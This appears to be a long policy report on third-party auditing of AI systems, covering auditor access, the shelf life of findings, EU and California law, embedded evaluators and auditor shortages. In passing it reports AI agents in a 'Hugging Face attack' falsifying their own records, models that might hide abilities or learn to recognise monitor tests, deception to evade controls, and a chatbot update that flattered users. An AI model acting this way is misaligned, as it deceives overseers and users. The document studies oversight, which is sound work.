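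Several techniques could give auditors more evidence without letting them take a company's secrets away. The simplest is a secure room at the developer's offices, where auditors use the company's computers and can't copy anything. International nuclear inspectors already work on site, and companies considering a merger let small "clean teams" see each other's confidential records. The METR team worked similarly. Secure rooms need no new technology, but they are slow and expensive, and the developer controls the equipment.

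An auditor could also work remotely through an interface that runs their analysis on the developer's servers and returns only the results. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access. In one version they mention, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and then submits them to run on the real one. Such an interface is difficult to design because some results that look harmless could be combined to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to a particular request and having someone else decide.

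A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. A developer could put a model into the enclave and an auditor could put in test questions without either seeing the other's material. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried the idea with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues point out that existing arrangements also require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

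Zero-knowledge proofs let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its model's weights, then prove that each test answer came from the model with that fingerprint, without showing the weights. This would prevent the swapped answers in Goyal and colleagues' second task, where black-box testing failed completely. The auditor would still have to confirm that customers were using the same model.

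An auditor can use a zero-knowledge proof only to answer a question that someone has already specified, not to look through a model or a set of logs for problems that nobody has thought of. The calculations would also probably have to become much more efficient before developers could use these proofs reliably on large models.

For now, secure rooms are the most practical option for sensitive records and white-box work. They weaken the argument that secrecy rules out deeper access, but the developer's staff must still prepare the systems and supervise the visiting auditors.

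### What would settle the dispute

Better auditing games could answer much of the question about access. Researchers could randomly assign teams to black-box access, black-box access with documents and logs, or full access to the model and the records. Each team would then try to identify which copies of a model contain planted faults. Every team would need the same time and budget, since a team with more of either might do better regardless of its access. The researchers would count false alarms as well as missed faults.

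Such a study would have to be much larger than the games so far. If auditors found 40% of the faults with one kind of access and 47% with another, researchers would need nearly 800 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is realistic only with automated auditors. White-box tools achieved about this much improvement in one part of *AuditBench*. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 80%, researchers would need a little over 20 trials of each, which human teams could manage.

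A company could test developers' fears about leaks by hiring people to pose as auditors and try to take trade secrets or model weights out of a secure room or through a remote interface. The security argument against deeper access would be weak if they usually failed, but if they often succeeded, auditors should probably have less access until the protections improved.

The access an auditor needs probably depends on the kind of audit, as it did in Goyal and colleagues' three tasks. They recommend that rules specify the access, data and computing power needed for each purpose. A bias audit of a hiring tool may need thousands of applicants' records but no access to the tool's internals. An audit of whether a developer kept its safety promises needs documents, logs and interviews. The case for white-box access is strongest when the auditor has to look for abilities or intentions that a model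 might hide, but the methods for using such access are also least reliable for that task.

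## How long an audit's findings hold as a system changes

Even an auditor with full access can only describe a system as it was when they examined it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as they stood on July 15 and came out on November 5, 113 days later. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By the time readers learned of that doubt, Anthropic's staff may already have been using newer models.

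### Evidence at each stage of a system's life

Some evidence lasts for years and some disappears within days, so an auditor's timing matters as well as their access. The last column of the table lists the main laws in force in December 2026.

| Stage | What an auditor can examine | What is hard to check later | Law in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and design | Sources of training data, filtering rules, the system's intended purpose | Deleted data, and options that designers rejected without a record | EU AI Act: makers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documents |
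| Training | Partly trained versions, logs, tests along the way | How unsaved versions behaved | EU AI Act: the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations |
| Use inside the developer | Staff permissions, monitoring, logs of AI agents | Activity that nobody logged | California's SB 53: large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months |
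| Release | The final model, its safeguards, the release decision | How the filters worked on release day | SB 53: a public report with each new frontier model. EU AI Act: testing and risk reduction for the largest models. New York City: a bias audit within the year before use |
| Adaptation by other companies | New instructions, further training, connected data | Private copies of openly available models | New York City's law, if the product screens job applicants. EU rules on general-purpose models, if the further training is very large |
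| Updates | Differences between versions, and the reasons for them | The old version, unless someone kept it | SB 53: a new report for a "substantially modified" frontier model |
| Withdrawal | Stored weights, logs and documents | The behaviour of a model that nobody can run | SB 53: developers keep for five years whatever they redacted from published documents |

Most outside tests of frontier models have taken place shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff run the model. Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which arose so early in development that no test of a finished model could have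 caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the facts support the conclusion, since OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the attack.

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) had already proposed audits of training. The auditor would check the data, computing power and design of a training run, ideally before it started, because preventing a dangerous model is safer than detecting one. No law in the table requires this. The Commission learns through the EU notification that a very large model is coming, but the notification doesn't trigger an inspection.

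SB 53 deals most directly with developers' internal use of their models, although the state receives only the company's own summary. The EU act is weaker here, since one of its recitals suggests that its duties don't apply to a model a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

An audit of a general chatbot provides little evidence about a CV-scoring service that a recruitment firm builds on it. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Very few adaptations are that large. The recruitment firm would still take on the EU's duties for high-risk systems once those rules, which have been postponed, take effect.

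An investigation can end early if the developer withdraws the model. METR's researchers could not question the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. A law could require developers to keep a usable copy of any model involved in a serious incident. Storing the copy would be cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, but guarding it against theft would cost far more.

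### Hiring tools and chatbots

A hiring tool with a fixed formula gives the same CV the same score next year. An audit of the formula therefore holds until someone changes the formula, but an audit of the tool's results can go out of date sooner because the applicants change. Suppose a tool advances 30% of men and 54 of 200 women, or 27%, for an impact ratio of 0.9. The next year the employer advertises more widely and another 200 women apply, of whom the tool advances 30. The women's rate is now 84 of 400, or 21%. If the men's rate stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.7 even though the formula hasn't changed.

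New York City's yearly audit would eventually catch this. But the city's law doesn't require a new audit when a tool is updated, so a vendor that redesigns its tool the day after an audit can benefit from the old result for up to a year. Still, an auditor can repeat the calculation with little effort whenever new records arrive.

After an audit, a chatbot's developer may retrain it, rewrite its standing instructions, adjust a filter or connect it to new tools, and each customer who builds on it makes further changes. Any of these changes might overturn a particular finding or leave it intact. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

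In a simple model where a finding has a chance q of becoming false each month, the chance that it is still true after m months is (1 − q)ᵐ. If q is 2%, the finding has a 78% chance of still being true after a year. If q is 10%, that chance is 28%, and the finding has about a one in three chance of being false by the time a report with METR's 113-day delay comes out. Nobody has measured the real rate. Auditors could estimate it by repeating the same tests on every version of an AI model and counting how many earlier conclusions no longer held. The rate probably differs a great deal between, for example, a finding about a company's release procedure and one about how often its chatbot gives bad medical advice.

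### A year of OpenAI releases

OpenAI's 2025 calendar shows what an annual audit would have covered. Suppose one auditor tested every model on sale at the end of March 2025, and in January 2026 another reviewed the company's records for all of 2025.

| 2025 | What OpenAI did | Tests in March | Review of records in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Released o3-mini | Covered | Could check the release tests |
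| February 27 | Released GPT-4.5 | Covered | Could check the release tests |
| April 14–16 | Released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Missed | Could check the release tests |
| April 25 | Updated GPT-4o, then began reversing the update on April 28 | Missed | Could check why staff approved the update |
| July 14 | Withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers | Finding partly obsolete | Could check the withdrawal |
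| August 5 | Published the weights of two gpt-oss models | Missed | Could check the release tests, but not what others did with the models |
| August 7 | Released GPT-5 | Missed | Could check the release tests |
| November 12 | Released GPT-5.1 | Missed | Could check the release tests |
| December 11 | Released GPT-5.2 | Missed | Could check the release tests |

The March tests would have covered only the first two releases in the table, plus older models. By the end of the year, OpenAI was replacing its main model after 29 days.

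For about three days in April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage some of their bad ideas. An auditor who tested the chatbot on one random day that year would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the problem. A review of OpenAI's records would have had a much better chance, because some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, as the company later explained. OpenAI released the update anyway, after good results from its other tests and from a trial with a small number of users. Its release process had no specific test for flattery.

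An Illinois-style audit of compliance is more like the January review. It could cover every release in the year, which is an advantage over testing a model once. But the public would have learned of April's faulty decision from the audit at least eight months after OpenAI had reversed it, too late to protect anyone who used the chatbot that weekend.

### What triggers a new assessment

Annual audits are easy to schedule and enforce, but their timing doesn't depend on how risky a change to the system is. Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment needs a new one only after a "substantial modification".

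A change to a system already on the market meets that definition if the original assessment did not plan for the change and it affects the system's compliance with the act, or if it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. For systems that continue to learn after release, the act exempts changes that the provider set out in advance in its technical documentation.

For example, a vendor might state at the outset that it will retrain its CV-scoring tool every month on new applications, with fixed limits on how far its accuracy may fall. Retraining within those limits needs no new assessment. The tool would need one if the vendor made an unplanned switch from the scoring formula to a chatbot and this affected compliance, or if the vendor began to sell the tool for choosing which employees to dismiss.

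Exempting planned changes from reassessment is sensible, since a tool that learns every day would otherwise need an assessment every day. But it gives vendors a reason to describe future changes broadly. Under a similar arrangement for medical devices in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews the maker's plan for future changes before approving it. By contrast, the vendor of an EU hiring tool writes the plan, assesses it without a notified body and then decides whether a later change fits it. A market surveillance authority can disagree, but usually only after the new version is in use.

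General-purpose models have no conformity assessment, so this trigger doesn't apply to them. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, signatories should instead update their safety report on a model when they have reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold. They must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

It remains unclear what the EU act requires before a model is released. Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. On a broad reading, this covers a developer that runs a dangerous experiment on an unreleased model, even if the experiment goes wrong. The clause does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment, but a developer could argue that it wasn't conducting a real-world test because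 it never meant its agents to leave the simulation. One argument against the broad reading is that the act expects developers of the largest general-purpose models to manage risks throughout a model's life, which the Commission's guidance treats as starting with the main training run. The narrower reading seems better suited to the act's purpose, but a developer would have a serious argument in court for the broad one.

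### Incident reports under SB 53

An incident can show that an earlier audit finding was wrong, so it is a reason to re-examine the finding. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The definition is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model only if the event causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds as the Illinois act (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased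 catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack does not clearly fit any of these. There are no reports that it injured anyone or caused damage on that scale. Some agents falsified their own records, and the exception for tests may not apply because the benchmark tested hacking, not deception. OpenAI could still argue that small falsifications did not materially increase catastrophic risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the threshold, and notes that the public knows about most of them because companies chose to report them.

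This weakens the law's purpose. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), SB 53 lets companies design their safety practices in return for evidence that can inform later laws. California still has to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Legislators would want evidence about an attack by hundreds of agents on another company, for example. Under SB 53, even a reportable incident does not trigger an outside audit. The state receives a report and then has to decide what to do.

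### Ways to keep findings current

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds. An auditor might write that a chatbot rarely helps with cyberattacks as long as the developer keeps the same weights and filters and does not connect it to new tools. If one of those conditions failed, the finding would automatically lapse. The conditions are easy to write down, but someone has to tell readers when one fails, and usually only the developer knows. It is also hard to decide how strict the conditions should be. If every change to the chatbot's instructions cancels a finding, a developer that edits them weekly will have no finding that lasts more than a week. Looser conditions might leave a finding in force after an important change.

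Major releases and serious incidents could also trigger a new review. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so six complete audits of this kind a year would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million. A large developer could afford that, but each audit would also require scarce specialists. Auditors could reduce the work by repeating only the tests that a change might affect, but they would need to guess correctly which tests those are. For example, few people would have guessed that an update to ChatGPT's personality needed a safety review.

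Automated monitoring is much cheaper for faults that auditors already know how to test. Suppose a monitor sends a chatbot 3,000 short test messages a day at two cents each, which costs $60 a day, or about $22,000 a year. If the chatbot normally fails 1% of the tests, the monitor will record about 30 failures a day. An alarm set at 45 failures would go off by chance about twice a year. If the true failure rate rose to 1.5%, the alarm would go off on about half of days, so auditors would probably learn of the change within a few days. But the monitor would have missed OpenAI's April update unless its tests included some for flattery. A model might also learn to recognise messages that arrive every day.

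Auditors could focus more on the organisation, since a company's release procedure and safety culture usually change more slowly than its models. Brundage and colleagues recommend occasional deep reviews of these, combined with automated checks of whatever changes quickly. In OpenAI's case, an auditor could have asked beforehand whether doubts from expert testers were enough to stop a release. But a company with excellent procedures can still release a dangerous model if its tests are poor, and auditing an organisation takes many interviews.

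Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) combine several of these ideas in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They prefer "assurance" to "audit" because they associate audits with checking results for violations after a system is in use. Their assessors would return at several points in a system's life, examine both the process and the results, and recommend improvements.

The framework has four parts. A table sets out who is responsible for what at each stage, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews the people involved, who may include managers, developers, users and members of affected communities. The assessor uses a scoring guide to compare the system with good practice at every stage, and a report template to turn the results into recommendations.

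Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two tools, one that tags business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with practical experience of auditing, assurance or governance. They found early evidence that the framework was usable in both organisations and could identify problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

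This is encouraging, but the researchers ran both trials themselves, and two trials can't show whether a different team would have reached the same conclusions or whether a simpler audit would have found the same problems. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the framework needs larger and longer studies. Until then, the claim that repeated assessment keeps findings accurate as a system changes remains untested. A general-purpose chatbot would be harder to audit than either tool because it has many more kinds of users and affected people to interview.

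### Embedded evaluators

An outside team could also stay at the company and see changes as they happen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in a September 2026 essay that called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic would start doing this without waiting for other developers. The evaluators' job would include checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess its training process as well as its finished products.

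Anthropic began in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments, and lists the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. Anthropic's criteria for independence include a requirement that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

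Amodei's terms let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. METR can disclose that the company has redacted something and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR reported the first results under these terms in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other AI developers. METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and without seeing it, outsiders can't judge whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

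The access did reveal something the public would not otherwise have learned. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more uncertain private version, in which the company thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public statement was arguably accurate, so an outsider without the private report could not have corrected it.

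Critics doubt that evaluators can stay independent in these conditions. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need access to staff, because a million documents alone would be of no use to them. But he thinks auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also object to the redaction terms. Edwards expects commercial and political interests to decide what the company removes.

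Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR was too close to the industry from the start. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many METR employees from examining Anthropic, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

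Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, since government examiners sometimes work inside large banks, but that precedent also supports the critics. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what its supervisors had missed. His 2009 report found that the supervisors had been too deferential to the banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. They were public employees and had legal powers that METR's staff lack.

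In its 2023 paper, before it sought this kind of work, Apollo warned that a developer's internal auditors may be lenient because they don't want colleagues to see them as slowing things down. An outside evaluator who shares an office with the developer's staff for a year could come under similar pressure. One remedy is to rotate evaluators. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, normally limits them to seven years at one site. AI evaluators might need much shorter postings, but they would then leave just as they had learned how the company works.

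### California's ASSURE Act

On December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1) in California, which would have the state, rather than the developer, choose the evaluators embedded in large frontier developers. A developer would count as large if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB* that the bill would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's level. He strongly supports the bill but thinks it has technical faults to fix.

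The bill would address several of the gaps earlier in a model's life. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally, as well as before release. Bauer-Kahan intends the wider definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like those of summer 2026. Companies would have 24 hours to report such an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the state could also order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

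A developer could not dismiss a state-assigned evaluator for writing a critical report, which answers Gyges's objection about authority. It doesn't answer Chiodo's about friendship, since the evaluator would still spend time with the staff. With shorter deadlines, early reports will contain mistakes that the developer has to correct later, because it may know very little about an incident after 24 hours. Newsweek adds that some of California's proposed requirements could conflict with the Great American AI Act, but only if Congress passes that discussion draft as written.

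### What a trial would need to show

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators test the developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. This would make a trial easier to judge, because a claim such as "our monitoring covers every internal use of the model" is either true or false on a given day.

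A good trial would compare embedded evaluators with a team that visits once a year. With the developer's agreement, a third party could plant harmless breaches, such as a missing release test or an AI agent running outside the monitoring system. As with the auditing games, a little over twenty breaches for each team should be enough to reveal a large difference. The third party should also record how long each team takes to find each breach, since speed is the main reason to embed evaluators.

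Loss of independence would need a separate test. Evaluators who had never worked at the company could judge a sample of the same evidence after six months and again after a year. If the embedded team's conclusions were no more lenient than the outsiders', and the difference did not grow over time, the fear of capture would look exaggerated. If the embedded team became steadily more lenient, developers could try shorter postings or have outsiders write the final conclusions.

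Redactions need testing too. Someone the developer did not choose could read both versions of each report and decide whether the public one would mislead a careful reader. The trial should also record what the developer did after each unfavourable finding. A developer that received ten serious warnings and delayed nothing might have had good reasons each time, but it would have to explain them before anyone could call its evaluators an effective check.

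## Whether there are enough auditors for the work the laws create

METR has six people working inside Anthropic. It would need 48 to do the same at eight developers, but its entire staff in August 2026 was 35. The staff figure comes from *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 金融界 of a Business Insider interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Barnes said METR could raise enough money to become many times larger but could not find the people, even with advertised salaries of up to $503,000.

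How much this shortage matters depends on what a law requires auditors to do. Any competent analyst with clean records can calculate a hiring tool's impact ratios. People who can uncover hidden abilities in a frontier model may be harder to recruit as auditors, because they could probably get a job at the company that built it.

### Counting the auditors

Firms that offer some kind of AI assurance are fairly common. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), more than 524 companies operate in the British market, 161 assurance firms are based in the country, and the sector employs about 12,500 people. Independent assessors are a fairly small part of this market, which also includes firms that assess their own systems or sell tools. According to the roadmap, the quality of the market's products and services is unclear. People can earn certificates in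 AI assurance, but in September 2025 none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

Far fewer people test frontier models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes together had only "a few hundred" full-time employees working on frontier AI. They put Apollo Research at 15 to 20 staff. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had far fewer resources. If the worldwide total was 300, the British assurance sector had about 40 times as many people.

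Even that total is higher than the number of people who could carry out compulsory audits. A British government institute is unlikely to sign compliance reports for Illinois, and some of the nonprofits' staff do research or administration. METR and Apollo, two of the best-known private evaluators, together have about 55 employees.

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds. Developers can't hire them as auditors because they work for the regulator. But in July the European Union made the Commission itself responsible for the conformity assessment of any AI system that the AI Office supervises and that needs an outside assessment.

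Several observers think the AI Office is too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff on general-purpose AI alone by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted 200 in the compliance and safety units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Transformer also found that at least two of the office's staff had moved to the UK institute in 2025. Such moves help one government at another's expense without increasing the number of people in the field.

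Europe also needs notified bodies. The European Commission must keep a public list of the bodies designated under the AI Act, according to its online guide *Article 35*. Each designation covers only certain types of AI system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, so the length of the list will be a poor measure of capacity. For example, a company that makes face-recognition software cannot use a body designated only for medical scanners.

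No notified bodies for medical devices seem to have been designated under the AI Act by May 2026. That month, their trade association expected the designation procedure to start in early 2027. National governments were partly responsible. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the August 2, 2025 deadline, most member states were behind schedule in naming the authorities that would apply the act. Some had fallen behind in naming the authorities that designate notified bodies, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*.

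### The medical device precedent

The EU had a similar shortage after 2017, when it adopted stricter rules for medical devices, partly in response to a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The rules required every notified body, including those that had certified devices for decades, to apply for a new designation.

| Date | Notified bodies for medical devices |
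|---|---|
| Early 2010s | Around 80 under the old rules |
| 2017 | Just under 60 under the old rules, after stricter inspections |
| January 2019 | The first designation under the new rules, about 14 months after applications opened |
| May 2021 | About 20 when the new rules began to apply, a year late because of the pandemic |
| 2025 | A little over 50 |

A backlog built up while there were few notified bodies. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for certificates under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued 1,990. Getting a certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months. About 21,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, and the Commission expected only about 7,000 new ones to have been issued by then. In March 2023 the EU therefore extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

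The rules for diagnostic tests, such as blood tests, increased demand even more sharply. The share of tests that needed a notified body rose from about 8% to about 80%, but in autumn 2021 only six bodies were designated to assess them. The EU postponed the deadlines in 2022 and again in 2024.

The shortage of notified bodies was only part of the problem. Many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files, and the new rules required more clinical evidence. Each deadline extension also gave manufacturers a reason to wait for the next one. The number of bodies later recovered, which supports the view that a legal duty can rebuild an audit market. But the recovery took about six years from the first designation, even though most of these bodies already had the offices, clients and experienced assessors that an organisation auditing AI for the first time has to find.

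Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, thinks the AI Act could repeat this experience. Its *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026) includes large testing companies such as BSI, DEKRA and DNV. In October 2025 Team-NB warned the Commission that a lack of notified bodies would put enforcement at risk and delay new products (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). It feared that unclear rules would lead to incomplete applications, which need extra rounds of review, and that overly detailed qualification requirements would force notified bodies to hire many more specialists. It also asked the Commission to consider compensating its members for rising costs, so it had a financial reason to stress the problem.

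In May 2026, after legislators had agreed to delay the rules for AI in medical devices to August 2028, Team-NB warned that the delay was not enough. It complained that legislators had left almost two years "largely unused". Designation of notified bodies could start only after the EU and national governments had adopted further legal acts, perhaps in early 2027, which would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. Late technical standards would also complicate each assessment. Team-NB expected bottlenecks towards the deadline and a "failed implementation" of the act for medical devices.

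The earlier delays make this warning plausible. If the first designation again took 14 months from early 2027, it would come in spring 2028. A certification that took another 13 months would end in spring 2029, well after the deadline. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because an assessor who already reviews a device only has to add the AI Act's requirements. The final regulation also lets bodies apply once for designation under several laws, and allows some existing bodies to assess AI systems without a new designation until January 2028. On this timetable, however, that permission would expire a few months before the first new designation.

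### What slows the supply

Evaluators compete with developers for the same people. Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, a blog post critical of METR, quotes the nonprofit's advertisement for a cyberforensics specialist at $402,048 to $578,583 a year. Few nonprofits pay so much, but developers can also offer shares that may become worth more than the salary. Anthropic requires its outside evaluators to hold no equity in the company, so some former employees would have to give up very valuable shares to audit it.

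A single audit can also require a wide range of skills. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in development. For example, a team can't judge whether engineers filtered training data well if nobody on it understands how filtering is done. Some audits need less than Chiodo's rule demands, since an accountant can check whether a release committee met without knowing how to train a model. The rule fits better when auditors must judge whether the committee's decision was sound.

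Research for the British government by the Alan Turing Institute similarly found that every kind of AI auditor needs to understand risks, regulation, ethics and the industry in question. Those who examine a company's governance also need leadership and strategic skills, while technical assessors need to know more about complex AI systems. Audit firms mostly train their own staff because outside courses are expensive or have little practical use, and newcomers have no clear route into the profession.

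Auditors also need staff to protect secrets. According to Ottenheimer, METR disclosed that someone stole a digital key and used it to spend about $600,000 of METR's computing credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. METR also learned from a stranger about a fault that had exposed unpublished test data. An organisation of 35 people may struggle to meet a large developer's security expectations, and each security engineer it hires takes the place of someone who could test models.

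Rules on conflicts of interest reduce the supply further, especially in the smallest specialties. California's AB 1405 bars people from auditing a company where they held a relevant job in the past year. Such a rule does little harm in accounting, where thousands of others can do the work. But suppose only 12 available people can properly test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and five of them recently worked for the same developer. Only the other seven could audit that developer, and they may have other engagements. The rule is still sensible, because auditors who helped design a safeguard will struggle to judge it fairly.

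### Accreditation, standards and liability

Accreditation could help clients recognise good auditors, but accreditors need standards to judge them by. The most relevant international standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. It sets requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. UKAS was piloting accreditation for this kind of certification when the British roadmap came out. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can show that a company has a process for handling AI risks, but not that anyone has tested whether its model can break into a bank's computer systems.

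The British government also considered certifying individual audit methods, such as a procedure for measuring bias. It decided the market was not ready, partly because certification could imply agreement about methods that does not exist. The process might also be slow. The roadmap cites a survey of cybersecurity certification in which approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. If an AI auditor waited a year for approval, its certified method might no longer work on the newest models.

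Small firms may also refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor's liability could be out of proportion to its fees. If an auditor charges $500,000 and a court holds it responsible for $1 billion in damage, it loses 2,000 times its fee. Researchers can also lose their accounts if they break a developer's terms of use while testing its model. Developers could solve that problem without legislation by promising not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith.

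Developers also waste some of the existing capacity. Testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, and that several teams often shared one connection with a limit on how many requests they could send. Raising that limit would let the same people run more tests at little cost to the developer.

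Better tests can be expensive as well. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test based on undisclosed software flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million, roughly as much as a complete audit at one of the two lower assurance levels.

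### An exemption for developers who find no evaluator

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly allows for a shortage of evaluators. Signatories that develop the most capable models promise to have independent outsiders test each model for every systemic risk it may pose, such as help with cyberattacks. The code makes exceptions for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable earlier model, and for a developer that looked early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. Its example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

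The second exception is reasonable, since a rule that nobody can follow would only delay releases or encourage poor audits. But a developer could make its own search fail. If it offers five days of access and insists on approving every published sentence, good evaluators may decline, and the developer can report that it found none. The developer also makes the first judgement about who is qualified. Twenty business days is a short time for a small organisation to find people who are available and have no conflicts of interest.

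The AI Office could prevent much of this by asking each developer that uses the exception whom it approached, what terms it offered and why the evaluators refused. The answers would also be some of the best available evidence about the shortage. Training more people would help if evaluators mostly refused because they had no staff, but not if they mostly refused because of the terms.

### How many auditors the laws need

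The number of auditor-days needed in a year is the number of systems multiplied by the audits each one needs per year and the auditor-days each audit takes. Dividing that by the days an auditor works in a year, say 200, gives the number of full-time auditors. For example, auditing 1,000 systems once a year at 60 auditor-days each takes 60,000 auditor-days, or 300 full-time auditors. Auditing them quarterly takes 1,200.

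Nobody publishes the number of days that AI audits take, but the cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues allow a rough guess for frontier developers. They put a limited audit (AAL-1) at $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one (AAL-2) at $1 million or more. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, or $2,000 a working day, the limited audit would pay for 150 to 300 auditor-days, and a $1 million audit would pay for 500 auditor-days. The true numbers are probably lower, since part of the fee covers computing power and overheads.

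| Hypothetical duty | Audits a year | Auditor-days per audit | Full-time auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audits for 2,000 employers | 2,000 | 5 | 50 |
| One AAL-1 audit a year for eight frontier developers | 8 | 150–300 | 6–12 |
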